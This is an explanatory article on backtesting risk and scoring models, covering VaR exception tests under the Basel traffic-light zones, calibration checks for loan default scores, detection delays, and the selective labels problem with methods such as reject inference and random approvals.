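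The method helps more when someone can obtain outcomes early. A radiologist can examine an X-ray today and an investigator can look into an insurance claim within days, but nobody can find out today whether a borrower will default within a year. Zhang and colleagues tested a version for outcomes that arrive only at some steps, but between those steps it relies on a bound calculated without outcomes, and therefore on that bound's assumptions. For new loans, a lender can combine a confidence-based estimate with checks on its data feeds, but it has to wait to see which borrowers default before it knows whether the estimate was right.

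## How does backtesting compare past decisions with outcomes?

A year after it made its decisions, the lender can compare the scores with what the borrowers did. This backtest has five steps:

1. Record: on the day of the decision, the software stores the score, the inputs, the threshold, the action and the version of the model, in a form that nobody can change later.
2. Wait: the lender lets every loan in the batch reach the same age, here 12 months.
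3. Match: it links each stored score to the outcome of that loan.
4. Compute: it calculates an error, such as the number of defaults above the expected 280.
5. Compare: it checks the error against a limit that it chose before it saw any outcomes.

The record has to contain the score the system gave at the time. Suppose a faulty feed turned debts into zeros in March and the credit bureau corrected its data in May. If the lender recalculates the March scores from the corrected data, the new scores will look normal and the backtest will miss the fault.

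The loans have to reach the same age because the lender can identify defaults sooner than non-defaults. A borrower can default in the second month, but the lender has to wait all twelve months to know that a borrower hasn't defaulted. If the lender counted only the loans whose outcome it knew after six months, nearly all of them would be defaults.

Failed matches can hide a problem too. Suppose the lender moves troubled accounts to a collections system that gives them new account numbers, so 60 of the 280 defaulters can't be matched. The backtest then counts only 220 defaults, which makes the model seem too cautious.

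### Running a new rule over old data

Investors often use the word backtesting in a different sense, to mean running a new rule over old data to see how well it would have done. These tests tend to overstate the rule's performance because of hindsight and repeated trials.

A backtest benefits from hindsight when its data include information that nobody had at the time of the decision. Palomar, in *Backtesting Portfolios*, calls this look-ahead bias and gives the example of a stock-market timing rule whose impressive results disappeared when another researcher re-examined them. A lender makes the same mistake if it tests a new model on today's credit files, which include debts that people took on after they applied. A language model's training data may also have included the outcomes of the decisions it is tested on.

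Testing many rules on past data and choosing the best one can make that rule look better than it is, even when the data are clean. Suppose an analyst tests 20 rules, each of which selects a different 1,000 old loans and has a true default rate of 4%. The average rule will show 40 defaults, but the best of the 20 will typically show about 29. If the lender adopts that rule, it should still expect 40 defaults in the next 1,000 loans. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) studied how this kind of overfitting affects later performance. They distinguish performance on new data from in-sample performance, which they define as performance simulated on the data used to design the strategy.

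A backtest of recorded predictions avoids both problems, because each prediction was made before its outcome and each case has only one. But it can't evaluate a rule that nobody has used yet.

### Value-at-risk and the Basel zones

Banks have used formal backtests on their market-risk models since the 1990s. These models estimate how much a bank could lose when the prices of its shares, bonds and other holdings change. They suit backtesting well because the outcome is known the next day and every trading day adds a new case.

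Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a stated share of days. If the one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. A day when the bank loses more than the VaR is called an exception, and the model's coverage is the share of days without one.

The rules come from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tells banks to count the exceptions over the latest 12 months, or about 250 trading days. If the model is accurate and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

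P(k) = C(250, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The average is 2.5 exceptions. The Committee sorts the results into three zones. The amber zone starts at five exceptions, because an accurate model has five or fewer with a probability of at least 95%. The red zone starts at ten, where that probability reaches 99.99%. The table uses the probabilities and multipliers in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version.

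| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | True coverage 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models with 97% coverage and 43.9% of those with 98%. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4%, but the supervisor would then accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage and 76.4% of those with 98%. The Committee rejected a single cut-off because no number of exceptions keeps both kinds of error low.

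The amber zone allows a response between accepting a model and banning it. The bank can present more information about its model, and the supervisor raises the multiplier on its capital requirement. The Committee chose increases that should roughly restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 1.13 times the 98% VaR, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70 (1.50 × 1.13). In the red zone, the increase is automatic and the supervisor may ban the model.

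The difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters for capital. With normally distributed results, the 97% VaR is 1.88 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. A bank that reports the lower figure as its 99% VaR understates its risk by about a fifth.

An amber result is also weaker evidence of an inaccurate model than the table may suggest, because most models may be accurate. Suppose that out of 1,000 banks, 900 have accurate models and 100 have models with 97% coverage. About 97 of the accurate models and 87 of the inaccurate ones will have five or more exceptions, so slightly more than half of the banks outside the green zone will have accurate models.

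### What counts as the outcome?

VaR describes the bank's holdings at the end of a day, but the bank keeps trading and earning fees the next day. Trading within the day can cause a loss that the model was not designed to predict, and fee income can hide a loss that it should have predicted. The Committee therefore requires two calculations. The hypothetical result revalues yesterday's holdings at today's prices, as if the bank had not traded. The actual result includes the day's trading, but the current rules exclude fees from both results. The bank counts the exceptions for each result separately and reports the larger number.

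The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* also counts a day as an exception if the bank can't calculate the VaR or the result for that day. A lender could apply the same rule to loans it can't match, at least as a worst case.

Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days should expect 12.5 exceptions a year, five times as many as with an accurate model, yet it would stay within the limit of 12 in about 52% of years. The limit at the 97.5% level would catch some of these desks.

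### Kupiec's test for the number of exceptions

The zones apply to one coverage level and, as published, to 250 days. A test by Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, works for any number of cases and any expected rate. It asks how much better the observed rate of exceptions explains the data than the promised rate does. For x exceptions in n days, a promised rate p and an observed rate p̂ = x/n, the likelihood ratio is

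LR = 2 · [ x · ln(p̂/p) + (n − x) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ]

If the two rates are equal, LR is 0. If the model is accurate and n is large, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For seven exceptions in 250 days, p̂ is 2.8% and

LR = 2 · [ 7 · ln(2.8) + 243 · ln(0.972/0.99) ] = 2 · (7.21 − 4.46) ≈ 5.5

The test therefore rejects the model. Six exceptions give 3.6, which is not enough.

The test is weak with only a year of data. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's finding that the test has a 65% chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage using one year of data, and roughly a 90% chance using two. Campbell puts the one-year cut-off at eight exceptions, but the formula rejects a model at seven or more, and a cut-off of seven also fits the 65% figure better.

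With so few exceptions, the critical value of 3.84 is only approximate. A year without any exceptions gives an LR of 5.0 (counting 0 · ln 0 as 0), so the test rejects the model as too cautious. But an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the actual false alarm rate is 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, found that the standard critical values of several such tests can be highly misleading in small samples. They instead took critical values from many series simulated from an accurate model.

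### Exceptions that come in clusters

A model can have the right number of exceptions and still be faulty. If it reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent, it will underestimate risk for weeks and produce most of its exceptions during those weeks. Campbell points out that four exceptions in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread over the year, yet four leave the bank in the green zone.

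Christoffersen proposed a test for this in 1998. It compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows a normal day. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a normal day was followed by an exception, n₁₁ the number of times an exception was followed by another, and so on. The estimated probabilities are

π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁), π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁), π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁)/(all pairs of days)

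and the likelihood ratio is

LR = 2 · [ n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + n₀₁ ln π₀₁ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π ]

Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all in a row. An exception followed three of the four exceptions (π₁₁ = 75%) but only one of the 245 normal days (π₀₁ = 0.4%). The likelihood ratio (LR) is 23.5, far above the limit of 3.84. Kupiec's test gives only 0.8, because four is not an unusual number of exceptions in 250 days.

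However, Christoffersen's test looks only at consecutive days. If five exceptions fall on every second day within two weeks, no exception directly follows another, and the LR is just 0.2. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, measure the gaps between exceptions instead. They square the number of days before the first exception, between each pair of neighbours and after the last one, and add up the squares. The sum is smallest if the exceptions are evenly spaced and grows if they bunch together. If the five exceptions fall on days 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108, it is

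100² + 4 · 2² + 142² = 30,180

For five exceptions at random times, the average is about 17,900. In simulations with changing volatility, Ziggel and colleagues' test had the most power in 29 of 54 settings. Christoffersen's test had the most power in 12, mostly those where volatility changed fastest.

Real trading data are harder to judge than simulated data. Berkowitz and colleagues obtained 600 to over 800 days of results from each of four trading desks at a large international bank. The bank calculated VaR by historical simulation, which assumes that tomorrow's price changes will resemble those of a past period and so adapts slowly to changes in volatility. All four desks had bursts of volatility, yet none of the eight single-desk tests rejected the model for the first two desks. Four tests rejected it for the third desk, which had only one exception in the whole period, and two rejected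 it for the fourth. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that the samples were short and that the bank may have adjusted its simulations in ways they couldn't see.

Counting exceptions also ignores their size, since a loss of $11 million and one of $100 million both exceed a VaR of $10 million. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, check several VaR levels at once. With four levels, starting at 97.5%, an accurate model should average 243.75 days without an exception in every 250, and about 1.56 days with losses in each of the four ranges above the 97.5% level. If there are six exceptions, all in the most extreme range, counting exceptions at the 97.5% level alone doesn't reveal a problem, because six is close to the expected 6.25. Comparing all five counts with their expected values gives a chi-squared statistic of 17.3, well above the 5% limit of 9.5. These expected counts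 are small, so Kratz and colleagues also use a corrected version of the chi-squared test. In their simulations, tests with four or more levels detected inaccurate models much more often than tests with one.

### Loans that go bad together

The same counting works for loans if each default counts as an exception. Suppose the lender gave 1,000 loans a score of 5% and 66 of the borrowers defaulted. It expected 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of 6.9 if defaults are independent. The actual number is 2.3 standard deviations higher, so the lender would conclude that its model underestimates risk.

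But borrowers share an economy. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many get into trouble together. If every pair of loans has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of defaults is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

With ρ = 0.01, the term in square brackets is 10.99. The standard deviation rises to 22.8, so 66 defaults are only 0.7 standard deviations above the expected number. Even a tiny correlation between any two borrowers raises the standard deviation this much because 1,000 loans form about half a million pairs.

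At this correlation, more loans from the same year add little information about the default rate. A sample of 1,000 loans is as informative as 91 independent ones, and even a million are less informative than 100 independent ones. The correlation also makes false alarms more frequent. The lender's alert at 307 defaults among 7,000 loans would give a false alarm in about 5% of years if the loans were independent, but in more than a third of years with ρ = 0.01. To bring false alarms back down to 5% of years, the lender would have to raise the alert threshold to a default rate of more than 7%, when the expected rate is 4%.

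*A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (Tasche, 2003), where PD stands for probability of default, drew the same conclusion about the standard binomial test and derived limits that allow for correlation. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) reviewed the available tests of calibration and found none of them really powerful, largely because defaults are correlated. Later work does not always allow for this correlation. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020), for example, checks its scores with a one-sided binomial test and a four-colour traffic light, both of which assume binomially distributed defaults. Such checks can reject a good model in a recession or pass a bad one in a boom.

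Adding years of data reduces the variation in the average default rate more than adding loans does. In the example, averaging over five years with independent economic conditions reduces the standard deviation from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. If half of each year's economic deviation carries over to the next, the standard deviation falls only to about 1.5. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper that the European Banking Authority published in April 2026, corrects the binomial test for correlation between borrowers and between years. It looks for models with persistent miscalibration by applying the corrected test to data that the authority collected from 2017 to 2024.

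Whether a bad year counts as a malfunction depends on what the score is supposed to mean. If 5% is an average over good and bad years, 66 defaults are unremarkable. If it is a forecast for this year, the model failed to account for the worsening economy.

### Calibration tables, the Brier score and ranking

The predicted total number of defaults can be right even if the individual scores are wrong. A calibration table therefore compares predicted and actual defaults within each band of scores. In this example, the lender divides its 7,000 loans into five equal bands.

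| Band | Average score | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 1% | 14 | 28 | +3.8 |
| 2 | 2% | 28 | 35 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 3% | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 70 | 63 | −0.9 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 9% | 126 | 112 | −1.3 |
| Total | 4% | 280 | 280 | 0 |

The total number of defaults exactly matches the prediction, but the scores are too extreme. The safest borrowers default twice as often as predicted, and the riskiest default less often than predicted. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test adds up the squared gaps to get 18.4, which is above the 5% limit of 11.1 for five bands of new data, so the test detects the fault.

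This test also assumes that defaults are independent, but a recession is an unlikely explanation here because it would push all the bands in the same direction. Testing each band separately increases false alarms, just as testing each input column does, so *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) combines an exact binomial test for each rating class with corrections for the number of classes.

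A table can still hide errors within a band if scores that are too high for one group cancel out scores that are too low for another. The lender can make a separate table for each group it cares about, but each table then contains fewer defaults.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. It depends on both how well calibrated a model is and how well it separates safe borrowers from risky ones. AUROC measures only how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. The next table compares four possible results for the same 7,000 loans, with every loan in a band assigned the band's average score.

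| What happened | Defaults (280 expected) | Hosmer-Lemeshow (limit 11.1) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults as predicted in every band | 280 | 0 | 0.0376 | 0.70 |
| Scores too extreme, as above | 280 | 18.4 | 0.0380 | 0.65 |
| Scores worthless: 4% default in every band | 280 | 206 | 0.0392 | 0.50 |
| Twice the predicted defaults in every band | 560 | 298 | 0.0728 | 0.71 |

If a programmer swapped two columns and the scores became worthless, the lender would still see 280 defaults, and the Brier score would rise by only 4%. When outcomes are rare, most of the Brier score comes from how unpredictable each default is, which the model can do little to reduce. So a lender that monitors only this score could easily miss a complete failure. By contrast, when defaults double, the Brier score almost doubles, while AUROC stays about the same because the riskier bands still default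 more.

AUROC can also change without any fault in the model. It tends to be lower among borrowers who resemble each other, so a lender that tightens its approval threshold will probably see AUROC fall among the loans it approves. The lender therefore needs to check the total, the bands and the ranking together, though these checks don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

These measures test the scores, but the lender also wants to know whether its decisions were right. Its 10% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns, because a loan with a 10% risk then breaks even. The lender therefore checks the loans just below the threshold. Suppose it approved 300 loans with an average score of 9.5%, and 45 borrowers (15%) defaulted instead of the expected 28 or 29. If each repaid loan earned $100 and each default cost $900, the lender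 lost an average of $50 per loan, whereas the scores implied a profit of $5. The 16 or 17 extra defaults would be hard to notice in results for the whole portfolio.

### How long does detection take?

The time from the start of a fault to its detection has two parts:

time to detection = outcome delay + (cases needed ÷ cases per month)

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the fault. To detect a rise in the default rate from p₀ to p₁ with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the lender needs about

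n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

independent loans. For a rise from 4% to 5%, n is about 3,620. For a rise from 4% to 8%, it is only about 280. The table applies the formula to three invented systems and adds Kupiec's result for market risk.

| System | Change in the rate | Outcome delay | Time to collect the cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender with 7,000 loans a month | 4% to 5% | 12 months | half a month | 12.5 months |
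| Lender with 100 loans a month | 4% to 5% | 12 months | 36 months | 4 years |
| Hospital with 100 patients a day | 4% to 5% | 3 days | 36 days | 39 days |
| Bank's VaR model | 1% to 3% | 1 day | about 2 years | about 2 years |

The large lender's detection time is nearly all waiting for outcomes, and more data won't shorten it. The lender will make more than 80,000 further loans with the faulty model before it detects the fault. The bank's detection time is nearly all collecting cases, because exceptions are rare and there is only one trading result a day. The small lender has to wait both to collect cases and to learn their outcomes. If its default rate doubled to 8%, though, it would need less than three months of loans and could detect the fault after about 15 months.

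These figures assume independent cases. If the large lender's loans have a correlation of 0.01 and each year brings new economic conditions, the lender would need about 36 years of data to detect a rise in the default rate from 4% to 5% with the same reliability, and about three years to detect a doubling. It can detect a change much sooner by comparing its loans with similar lenders' loans from the same year. If its defaults rise by a quarter while theirs stay the same, the economy is probably not the reason.

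### Earlier signs of default

The lender can check for problems before the year is over, because some borrowers default early. Suppose a fifth of first-year defaults normally occur within four months. At the usual 4% default rate, 56 of 7,000 loans should then have defaulted by that time. If the rate is on course to double, there will be about 112 defaults, and the lender can be almost certain that something has changed. If the rate is on course for 5%, there will be about 70, and a test at the 5% significance level has only slightly more than an even chance of detecting the difference. The lender has to compare these loans with earlier loans at the same age, and the comparison assumes that defaults still occur at the same pace. If borrowers merely default sooner, the early count rises but the year's total stays the same.

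A proxy outcome can arrive even earlier. Suppose 70 of 7,000 borrowers (1%) normally miss their first monthly payment. If 105 miss it, the increase is more than four standard deviations, and the lender knows about it within two months of approving the loans. A wrong income figure or a wave of fraudulent applications could cause such a jump.

The proxy needs its own backtest. If 40% of the borrowers who missed their first payment in past years went on to default, those defaulters account for 28 of the 280 defaults, and the other 252 made their first payment on time. A fault that affects only borrowers who start missing payments in the tenth month will not show up in first payments.

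The link between the proxy and the outcome can also change. If a bank's payment system fails for a day, 100 reliable borrowers may miss a payment, and the lender gets a false alarm. If the lender starts letting new customers skip the first month, missed payments disappear for that month while the risk of default stays the same. The lender can use the proxy to decide which loans to investigate now, but it still has to count the defaults at 12 months.

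## How can a backtest cover the cases a system turned away?

A backtest covers only approved applicants, so it can show that the lender approved people it should have refused, but not that the lender refused people who would have repaid.

Suppose a software update makes the lender's system read "self-employed" as "unemployed". Every month, the system scores 1,000 applicants at about 20% risk when their real risk is 5%, and refuses them.

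| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Defaults predicted by the scores | 280 | 230 |
| Actual defaults | 280 | 230 |
| Default rate | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The default rate has improved and the scores of approved borrowers are still calibrated, so the backtest gives no sign of a fault. Yet 950 people a month who would have repaid get no loan. If each repaid loan earns $100 and each default costs $900, as before, the lender loses $50,000 a month in profit. A drift test would detect the fall in the approval rate from 70% to 60%, but a wave of applicants who really were unemployed would cause the same fall.

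Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised this as the selective labels problem in 2017. If D = 1 means that the lender approved an applicant, a backtest estimates P(Y|X, D = 1), the risk among approved applicants with inputs X. To judge its refusals, the lender needs P(Y|X), the risk among all applicants with those inputs.

Medical researchers have long known a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60. The hospital tests everyone the model flagged and a tenth of the rest, and finds 2 of the 20 cases the model missed. The model's recall is 40/42, or 95%, when measured on confirmed cases, but its real recall is 40/60, or 67%.

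Hospital data can hide the gap completely. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes datasets that record untested patients as healthy. In such a dataset, the other 18 missed cases would count as correct predictions. If doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, the data will also undercount missed cases among women.

### How large is the error?

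To measure the error, researchers need outcomes for people the system would have refused, and lenders rarely have any. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had approved in the normal way.

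The data also include 18,047 refused applications. Even if all of those applicants had defaulted, the default rate for approved and refused applicants together would be only 58%, below the random sample's 66%. Either the data leave out many refusals or the random sample was unusually risky. The first is more likely, because Monedo historically approved only 20–40% of applicants. At those approval rates, 73–84% of refused applicants would have to default for the overall rate to reach 66%.

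Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova had no random approvals, so they simulated the missing outcomes in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). They used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. From a fifth of the data, they estimated each applicant's probability of getting a loan and of defaulting, then drew artificial decisions and defaults from these probabilities. This gave them a known outcome for every applicant. Testing on funded applicants alone overstated the AUROC of models trained only on funded applicants. For all models, it understated the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

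This simulation is a mild case because it generated defaults from the recorded inputs alone, so a refused applicant was exactly as risky as a funded one with the same inputs. Real loan officers may have refused people for reasons the data don't contain.

Some fairness measures become meaningless when they are calculated only on approved cases. One common measure compares the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who get a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that among approved applicants this share is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero.

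In medicine, a model that works on tested patients can rank untested patients in reverse order of risk. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that predict acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the disease by catheterisation, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. In one hospital's emergency department, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation within 10 days, and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

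One study adapted three existing ECG models to predict which catheterised patients would get a stent or a bypass. Among those patients, AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the study used a substitute outcome, major cardiovascular events within 30 days, and AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478. Untested patients with higher scores were less likely to have such an event, so a hospital that relied on the scores would have sent home the patients at greater risk.

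Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to information that doctors have and the model lacks. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 have a disease that doesn't show on it. Because of symptoms or blood tests, doctors catheterise 60 of these 100 but only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Among the tested patients, 60 of 105 (57%) are ill, so the model learns to assign high risk to a normal ECG. Among the untested, only 40 of 895 (4.5%) are ill.

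A second experiment supports this. A separate model for each type of disease was trained on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing and run on the untested emergency patients. The models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while the model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310.

Part of the reversal comes from the change in outcome rather than the choice of patients. When cardiovascular events were the outcome for both groups, the angina model had an AUROC of only 0.402 even among catheterised patients. Events are also an imperfect sign of missed disease, since they can have other causes.

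### Filling in the missing outcomes

In lending, reject inference means guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans. The crudest version assumes they would all have defaulted. On Monedo's data, a scoring model trained that way had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model trained without refused applicants.

The usual version fits a model to approved borrowers and uses it to predict how refused applicants would have turned out. This assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded inputs are equally risky. Kozodoi and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when a fully automated system decides from recorded inputs alone. It fails if, for example, staff overrule the score because of a court judgment that isn't in the data. And if the lender has never approved anyone above its risk threshold, the model must extrapolate to people unlike any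 in its training data.

Kozodoi and colleagues draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, using an earlier score as the probability of default. They calculate the performance measure on approved and refused applicants together, repeat this with new draws, and average the results. The lender has to choose the earlier score carefully. If it uses the faulty scores it gave self-employed applicants, about 200 of the 1,000 will default in the simulation, and the refusals will look right. With scores from the version before the update, about 50 would default.

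Human experts can also supply the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, used data from a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. If staff almost always dismiss a certain kind of call, their method treats the dismissal as correct. A backtest can then flag a model that scores such calls as dangerous, because either the model or the staff must be wrong. But if the staff share a prejudice, the method copies it into the data. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates neurological predictions separately against real outcomes where these are certain and against clinicians' guesses elsewhere.

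### Lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people make lending decisions, one may refuse an applicant whom another would have approved. This could happen, for example, if a lender assigns applicants at random to two loan officers.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 700 |
| Defaults | 40 | 28 |
| Default rate among approved | 5% | 4% |

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a comparison called contraction for bail decisions, where judges differ in how many defendants they release. For the lender, the comparison starts with A's 800 borrowers, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 100 with the highest model scores. If 16 of those 100 defaulted, 24 defaults remain among 700 loans, fewer than B's 28, so the model has chosen better than B at the same approval rate.

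Contraction could expose the self-employment fault. The model would refuse self-employed people whom A had approved, and their repayments would show that it was wrong. But the method can't assess the 200 applicants A refused, and a lender whose software makes every decision has no lenient officer whose approvals the method could use.

The difference between the officers contains more information. A approved 100 more people than B and had 12 more defaults, which suggests a risk of 12% among the extra people. Economists call the random assignment an instrumental variable, because it affects who gets a loan but has no connection with who would repay. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general formula

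P(Y = 1|X) = Cov(D·Y, Z|X) / Cov(D, Z|X)

where Z is the officer and Cov is the covariance. With two officers it reduces to the same 12/100. For this to be the risk of all applicants with inputs X, the extra people A approves must be neither safer nor riskier on average than everyone else with those inputs. Chen and colleagues call such conditions overly strong. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, nevertheless report more accurate predictions after using the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to correct for missing outcomes.

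Even the narrower reading, that 12% is the risk of the extra people, holds only if A approves everyone B would. Officers can differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which one judge finds 59% of people liable and another finds 51% liable. The first looks stricter, but wrongly holds only 5% of careful people liable, compared with 45% for the second. Subtracting one judge's results from the other's would then mix people whom only the first finds liable with people whom only the second does.

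A lender that doesn't trust these assumptions can calculate bounds on the default rate without them. If none of A's 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate among all 1,000 is 4%, and if all of them would have, it is 24%. B's figures give 2.8% to 32.8%. Because the lender assigned applicants at random, both ranges must contain the same true rate (apart from sampling error), so it is between 4% and 24%. Bounds this wide would rarely reveal a fault. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only bounds when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information.

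### Weighting by the probability of each decision

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would do from data collected under another. For n cases, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / e(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here aᵢ is the action taken in case i and rᵢ is its result, such as a profit or a default. The old system took that action with probability e, and the new rule would take it with probability π. To estimate the default rate if every applicant got a loan, the lender sets π to 1 for approval, so each default counts 1/e times.

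Suppose a lender is certain to approve 5,000 applicants, 2% of whom would default, and has a 50% chance of approving each of another 5,000, 10% of whom would default. The lender sees 100 defaults in the first group and 250 among the 2,500 applicants it approves in the second. The raw default rate is 350/7,500, or 4.7%. Weighting counts each approved applicant in the second group twice, which gives 600/10,000, or 6%, the correct rate for all 10,000 applicants.

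The method fails if the second group's approval probability is zero. That group then has no loans to weight, so the formula returns 100/10,000, or 1%, without an error message. A probability close to zero makes the estimate unstable. At 0.1%, each default in the group counts 1,000 times, so one more or fewer changes the estimate drastically.

Most automated systems have this defect, because a fixed threshold approves each person with a probability of either 1 or 0. Human decisions can have it too. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. Chang and Wiens make the same point about doctors who test only patients with certain symptoms.

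The probabilities also have to reflect everything that influenced the decision. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, a model trained on tested patients had an AUROC of 0.378 on untested patients. Weighting the training data by testing probabilities estimated from the model's own inputs left the AUROC at 0.378. Using the true probabilities, which also depended on a clinical sign hidden from the model, raised it to 0.638.

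Doubly robust methods combine weights with predicted outcomes, as in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), and need only one of the two to be right. They did badly on Monedo's data. The table shows each method's typical error, which Kozodoi and colleagues measured by comparing its estimates with results on the random sample.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Default rate if the lender approves 20–40% |
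|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Weighting | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.051 | 11.7 points |
| Random outcomes drawn from earlier scores | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

Filling in outcomes from earlier scores worked far better than the other methods, but it was tested at only one lender, whose earlier scores were informative. A lender looking for a malfunction can't assume that its own earlier scores are informative. The doubly robust method had to be adapted because a lender sees no outcome for applicants it refuses.

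### Approving some applicants at random

The lender can avoid these assumptions by creating the missing outcomes. Each month it picks 2% of its 3,000 refused applicants at random and gives these 60 people a loan. If 12 of them default within the year, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 20%, with a 95% interval of

20% ± 1.96 · √(0.2 · 0.8 / 60) ≈ 10% to 30%

Everyone above the threshold now has a known approval probability of 2%, so weighting works again. Each of the 12 defaults counts 50 times, so the estimated default rate among all 10,000 applicants is (280 + 600)/10,000, or 8.8%. Unrecorded information can't bias the estimate, as long as staff don't veto any of the random approvals.

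The sample would also catch the self-employment fault, but detection would take about 15 months, including the wait for loan outcomes. Of the 4,000 applicants it refuses each month, the lender gives loans to 80 chosen at random, about 20 of them self-employed. The scores predict 4 defaults among those 20, and about 1 occurs. Even if the scores were right, one default or none would occur 7% of the time. Three months of loans give about 3 defaults where the scores predict 12, a result that would occur only about once in 1,000 times if the scores were right.

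This assumes that the lender checks self-employed applicants separately. If it looks only at the total, and the 20% scores of the other refused applicants are correct, it would see about 13 defaults a month instead of the expected 16. It would need about a year of loans to be confident that something was wrong.

The 60 loans earn $4,800 from the 48 people who repay and lose $10,800 on the 12 who don't. The net cost is $6,000 a month, compared with a normal monthly profit of $420,000 and the $50,000 cost of the undetected fault. The cost is much higher for riskier lending. At a default rate of 66%, as in Monedo's random sample, the same 60 loans would lose about $34,000. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such samples very costly.

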